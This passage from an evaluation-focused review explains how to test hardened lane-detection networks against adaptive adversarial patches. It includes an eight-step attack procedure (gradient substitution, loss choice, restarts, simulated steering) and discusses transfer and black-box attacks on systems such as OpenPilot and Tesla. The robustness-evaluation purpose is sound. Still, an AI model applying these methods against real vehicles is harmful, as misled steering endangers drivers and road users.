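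$$\frac{65-20}{80-20} = 75\%$$

of the success that training seemed to have taken away.

### Thirteen defenses that failed stronger tests

Developers often run adaptive attacks on their own defenses, but these attacks are not strong enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences. The developers of almost all of them had run adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of every defense, in most cases to that of an undefended network.

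The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the defenses' developers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Several developers had also combined their method with adversarial training, and many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. A lane detection system that combines adversarial training with image cleaning, like the one from Beihang University, should therefore be compared with the same detector without the cleaning.

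*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this as a cycle that has lasted over a decade, and counts adversarial training among the few defenses that survive adaptive attacks. But it adds that the protection does not extend to other kinds of attack, a serious limitation if the attacker can choose the patch.

### An adaptive test for a hardened lane detector

Tramèr and colleagues warn that no automatic procedure can replace thinking about how a particular defense works. The steps below apply their advice to road patches and are only a minimum.

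1. Attack the finished system. Use the final weights and include everything else the car runs, such as cropping, image cleaning, curve fitting and any verifier.
2. Work around parts that have no useful gradient. The attacker can run the real part in the forward pass and substitute a similar, differentiable function when computing the gradient. For a filter that removes noise, the substitute can simply return the image unchanged. If a part behaves randomly, average the gradient over many runs.
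3. Choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to its goal, such as bending the path to the left.
4. Try several losses and search methods, including one that uses only the detector's outputs. Such a method can work where the gradients are misleading.
5. Restart each search from different patterns, such as random pixels, photographs of dirt, pieces of lane line and the old patches. If the old patches are included and the software keeps the best result, the adaptive attack cannot do worse than the static one.
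6. Increase the number of steps until the success rate levels off.
7. Use patches that are larger than those in training, lie in other places and have other kinds of pattern.
8. Let the detector steer a simulated car, and count a scenario as a success for the attacker if any of the patches worked.

An attack that maximizes the detector's training loss could fail to change the steering even if the search worked perfectly. The loss might rise more from 500 false lane pixels beside the road than from 50 that shift the car's own lane, even though only the 50 would change the steering.

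Croce and colleagues found another problem with cross-entropy, the usual loss for segmentation. It directs the attack mostly at pixels the network already misclassifies. With two classes, a pixel's influence on the attack is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct class. A misclassified pixel with *p* = 0.01 therefore has about ten times the influence of a correctly classified one with *p* = 0.9.

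SEA is a set of three attacks. Two of them ignore pixels that are already misclassified, and one of those also gives extra weight to rare classes. The third uses a loss that gives little weight to pixels misclassified with high confidence. Each attack takes 300 steps: 90 at twice the allowed perturbation bound, 90 at 1.5 times the bound, and 120 at the bound itself. Starting with larger bounds helps the search avoid getting stuck. A road attacker could try something similar by starting with an oversized patch and shrinking it.

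Evaluators can choose the number of steps by experiment. SEA became much stronger when the steps increased from 50 to 300, but increasing them from 300 to 500 lowered the networks' scores by only about 0.1 points.

The attack itself is also worth testing to make sure it works. When Croce and colleagues raised the perturbation bound far enough, accuracy fell to zero, which they took as a sign that the gradients were usable. A patch that covers the whole road ahead should fool a lane detector almost every time, so if it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty.

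### Stronger tests of robust segmentation

Many lane detectors, including SCNN and RESA, are segmentation networks. The closest evidence on stronger attacks comes from general-purpose segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image as a road, a car, a bird and so on. These attacks change pixels across the whole image, each by at most about 8/255 of its range, so the results are more useful for judging the reliability of testing than for predicting the effect of patches.

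*On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023) tested networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) went further by running ten attacks on each of 22 hardened networks and keeping the most damaging result for each image. The table shows mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over all classes.

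| Network | Images | Clean mIoU | mIoU, earlier or weaker test | mIoU, stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | Cityscapes | 71.7% | 28.7% | 0.5% |
| PGD training, half clean images | Cityscapes | 69.0% | 25.8% | 0.7% |
| PGD training, attacked images only | Cityscapes | 42.5% | 19.0% | 10.1% |
| SegPGD-AT | PASCAL VOC | 74.5% | 17.0% | 0.02% |
| Croce and colleagues' smallest network | PASCAL VOC | 75.2% | 34.6% | 32.8% |

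For the Cityscapes networks, the weaker test is six-step PGD, and the stronger one combines several attacks of up to 120 steps. For the other two, the middle figure is the robustness the developers reported, and the last is the result of the ten attacks. PASCAL VOC is a collection of everyday photographs.

DDC-AT, a method for making segmentation networks robust, gave them almost no protection. Croce and colleagues found the same on PASCAL VOC, where the SEA attack cut DDC-AT's pixel accuracy from 92.8% to 0.2% with a perturbation bound of only 2/255. The SegPGD-AT result is less certain. The original network was not available, so Halmosi and colleagues trained a copy, which had a clean mIoU of only 51.6% in their test. This low score is partly due to a less favorable way of processing the test images, but the copy may also have been worse than the original.

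DDC-AT still had an mIoU of 14.3% after 120 steps of PGD. Its mIoU fell to 0.5% only when Halmosi and Jelasity used an attack that also disrupts the network's internal features. Bond and Lingg tested their lane detector only with PGD. They observed that the loss levels off after a few steps and concluded that ten steps were a good approximation of the worst case. But the DDC-AT result shows that a different attack can succeed where PGD has stopped making progress.

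Under six-step PGD, the network trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images looked more robust than the one trained only on attacked images, but it collapsed under the stronger attacks. Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that mixed training had obfuscated its gradients, making them less useful to PGD without removing the underlying weakness. Developers often mix clean and patched images when hardening a detector, so they should check for the same effect. Mixed training does not always cause it, at least with patches. Rao and colleagues trained a road-sign classifier on a set in which half the images were clean, and it still resisted a strong adaptive attack.

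Training only on attacked images is not enough either. In one experiment by Croce and colleagues, 50 epochs of training with two attack steps left a network with 2.6% pixel accuracy at a bound of 4/255. Using five attack steps raised this to 86.7%, as did keeping two steps but starting from an image classifier that was already adversarially trained. Starting from such a classifier might also reduce the computation needed to harden a lane detector, but it too prepares the network for faint changes rather than patches.

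### Small objects and thin lines

Croce and colleagues' networks have a weakness that their good average scores in the table don't show. The usual mIoU pools the pixels of each class over all the test images, so large objects dominate the score. Suppose one photograph contains a bird of 10,000 pixels and another a bird of 100 pixels, and the network finds only the large one. The pooled score for birds is 10,000/10,100, or 99%, but the average of the two photographs' separate scores is 50%.

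When Halmosi and colleagues averaged over images in this way, the mIoU of Croce and colleagues' smallest network fell from 74.1% on clean images to 13.2% under attack. The network had apparently learned to protect large objects at the expense of small ones. Other networks mostly protected the background. One had a pixel accuracy of 39.3% under attack, but only 8.2% when background pixels were excluded.

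Lane lines are thin, so most of a road image is background. If the lines cover 3% of the pixels, a network that finds none of them still has a pixel accuracy of 97%. High pixel accuracy under attack is therefore almost meaningless for a lane detector. Bond and Lingg instead used the F-measure, which would be zero for such a network.

### Re-optimized patches in classification and object detection

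Patch training has held up better than DDC-AT, but new patches usually undo part of the protection. We calculated the recovered share for the *Vax-a-Net* experiments on image classifiers as in the invented example, counting every misclassified image as a success. New patches covering a tenth of the image recovered 39% of the attack success lost to training, and those covering a quarter recovered 71%.

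The patch-trained classifiers of Rao and colleagues did worse against attacks that searched longer, and those of Wu and colleagues did worse against larger patches. Rao and colleagues also tested their attack on an earlier patch defense and found the defense ineffective.

Some object detectors held up better against new patches. Metzen and colleagues' traffic-light detector and the hardened Faster R-CNN in *REAP* both stayed fairly robust. This is encouraging for lane detection, but the traffic-light patches were tiny, while a dirty road patch can fill much of the lane ahead.

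### An audit of the lane studies

The table covers every lane study that trained a network to cope better with attacks or difficult roads, plus the Berkeley verifier. It shows whether the test attack was a patch and whether the researchers computed the attack against the hardened weights.

| Study | Was the attack a patch? | Recomputed on the hardened weights? | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and Lingg, adversarial training | No | Yes | 20 PGD steps, bound of 8/255 |
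| *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, robust loss | No | Yes, by implication | One FGSM step, with the size of the change varied |
| *Securing the Lane*, adversarial training or noise | Yes | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract |
| Beihang University, adversarial training and image cleaning | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract |
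| Zhang and colleagues, Attention Area Mixing | No, natural illusions | No | No attack |
| Wang and colleagues, random boxes, shadows and glare | No | No | No attack |
| Li and Dong, masked pre-training | No | No | No attack |
| Lian and colleagues, altered camera view | No | No | No attack |
| *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, separate verifier | Yes, and bounded changes | No, the detector was not hardened, but the attack did target the verifier | PGD until it converged, patches of up to 100 × 100 pixels |

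None of these studies has a clear yes in both middle columns. The two that attacked the hardened weights altered the whole image rather than a patch. The verifier study used patches and a two-stage adaptive attack, but the attack may have been too weak, and the detector itself had no special training.

*Securing the Lane* is the study most likely to have tested a hardened detector against a re-optimized patch. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, credits Blazevic and colleagues with training robust lane detectors, presumably in *Securing the Lane*, but its one-line summary does not describe the attack. For their earlier paper, *Highway Hijackers*, they built software that computes a patch against whichever network is steering. If they ran the same software on the hardened networks, it would have produced new patches automatically.

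Even a re-optimized patch would have been a fairly weak attack if it kept the earlier settings, which used only one camera frame, one loss and one steering direction. A hardened network might resist that patch but fail against one optimized over the car's whole approach, or one that steers the car left.

### How much 100 scenarios can show

Even a strong attack gives an uncertain success rate if the test is small. When a fraction *p̂* of *n* independent scenarios succeed, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

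$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

In the invented example, the static attack succeeds in 20 of 100 scenarios (95% interval about 12 to 28%) and the adaptive attack in 65 (56 to 74%). Chance could not plausibly explain a difference this large. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. If attacks succeed in 30 of 100 scenarios against one detector and 20 of 100 against another, the 95% interval for the difference is about −2 to 22 percentage points, so the second detector may be no better than the first.

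The formula breaks down when no attack succeeds, because it gives a range of zero. Instead, we can ask how high the true rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no successes:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.03$$

Zero successes in 100 scenarios are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 3%. With 60 scenarios, that limit rises to about 5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 scenarios without a success.

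These calculations assume that the scenarios are independent. One hundred clips from the same highway may share the same asphalt and light, so they contain less information than 100 clips from different roads. Running ten restarts in each of 100 scenarios makes the attack stronger, but the sample size is still 100, not 1,000.

Researchers can compare detectors more precisely by testing them on the same scenarios and counting those in which only one of them fails. But if the attack is too weak to find the patches that work, testing 10,000 scenarios will only give a more precise estimate of how often that attack fails.

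### Attackers who do not have the weights

A carmaker might object, with some justification, that adaptive white-box attacks are unrealistic because real attackers won't have the hardened network's weights. If the attacker has only an older, unhardened version of the detector, a static attack is the right test.

But an attacker often doesn't need the exact weights. In the tests by Sato and Chen, patches computed against one lane detector often diverted a car steered by another, and they also transferred between versions of OpenPilot. None of these networks was hardened, and patches may transfer less well to hardened ones. The results do show that keeping the weights secret reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

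The attacker could also train a substitute detector with the same published hardening method and optimize patches against it. If those patches kept about 70% of their success on the real detector, roughly as in the OpenPilot tests, the 65% success rate in the invented example would fall to about 46%, still more than twice the 20% measured with old patches.

Other attacks need only the detector's outputs. Sato and Chen's patches still worked in many scenarios when they estimated the gradients from those outputs, and their search for false lines never needed the weights. Carmakers cannot easily hide the outputs from a car's owner. Jing and colleagues, for example, read the detected lines from a Tesla. OpenPilot is open source, so its developers can hide little.

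Developers can measure how much keeping the weights secret protects a detector by hardening two copies from different random starting weights, optimizing patches against one copy, and testing them on the other. They should report the success rate of these transferred patches next to the white-box rate, because the weights may leak after the cars are on the road. If the transferred patches succeed more often than the white-box attack, the white-box attack is too weak, and the developers need to improve it before trusting either rate.
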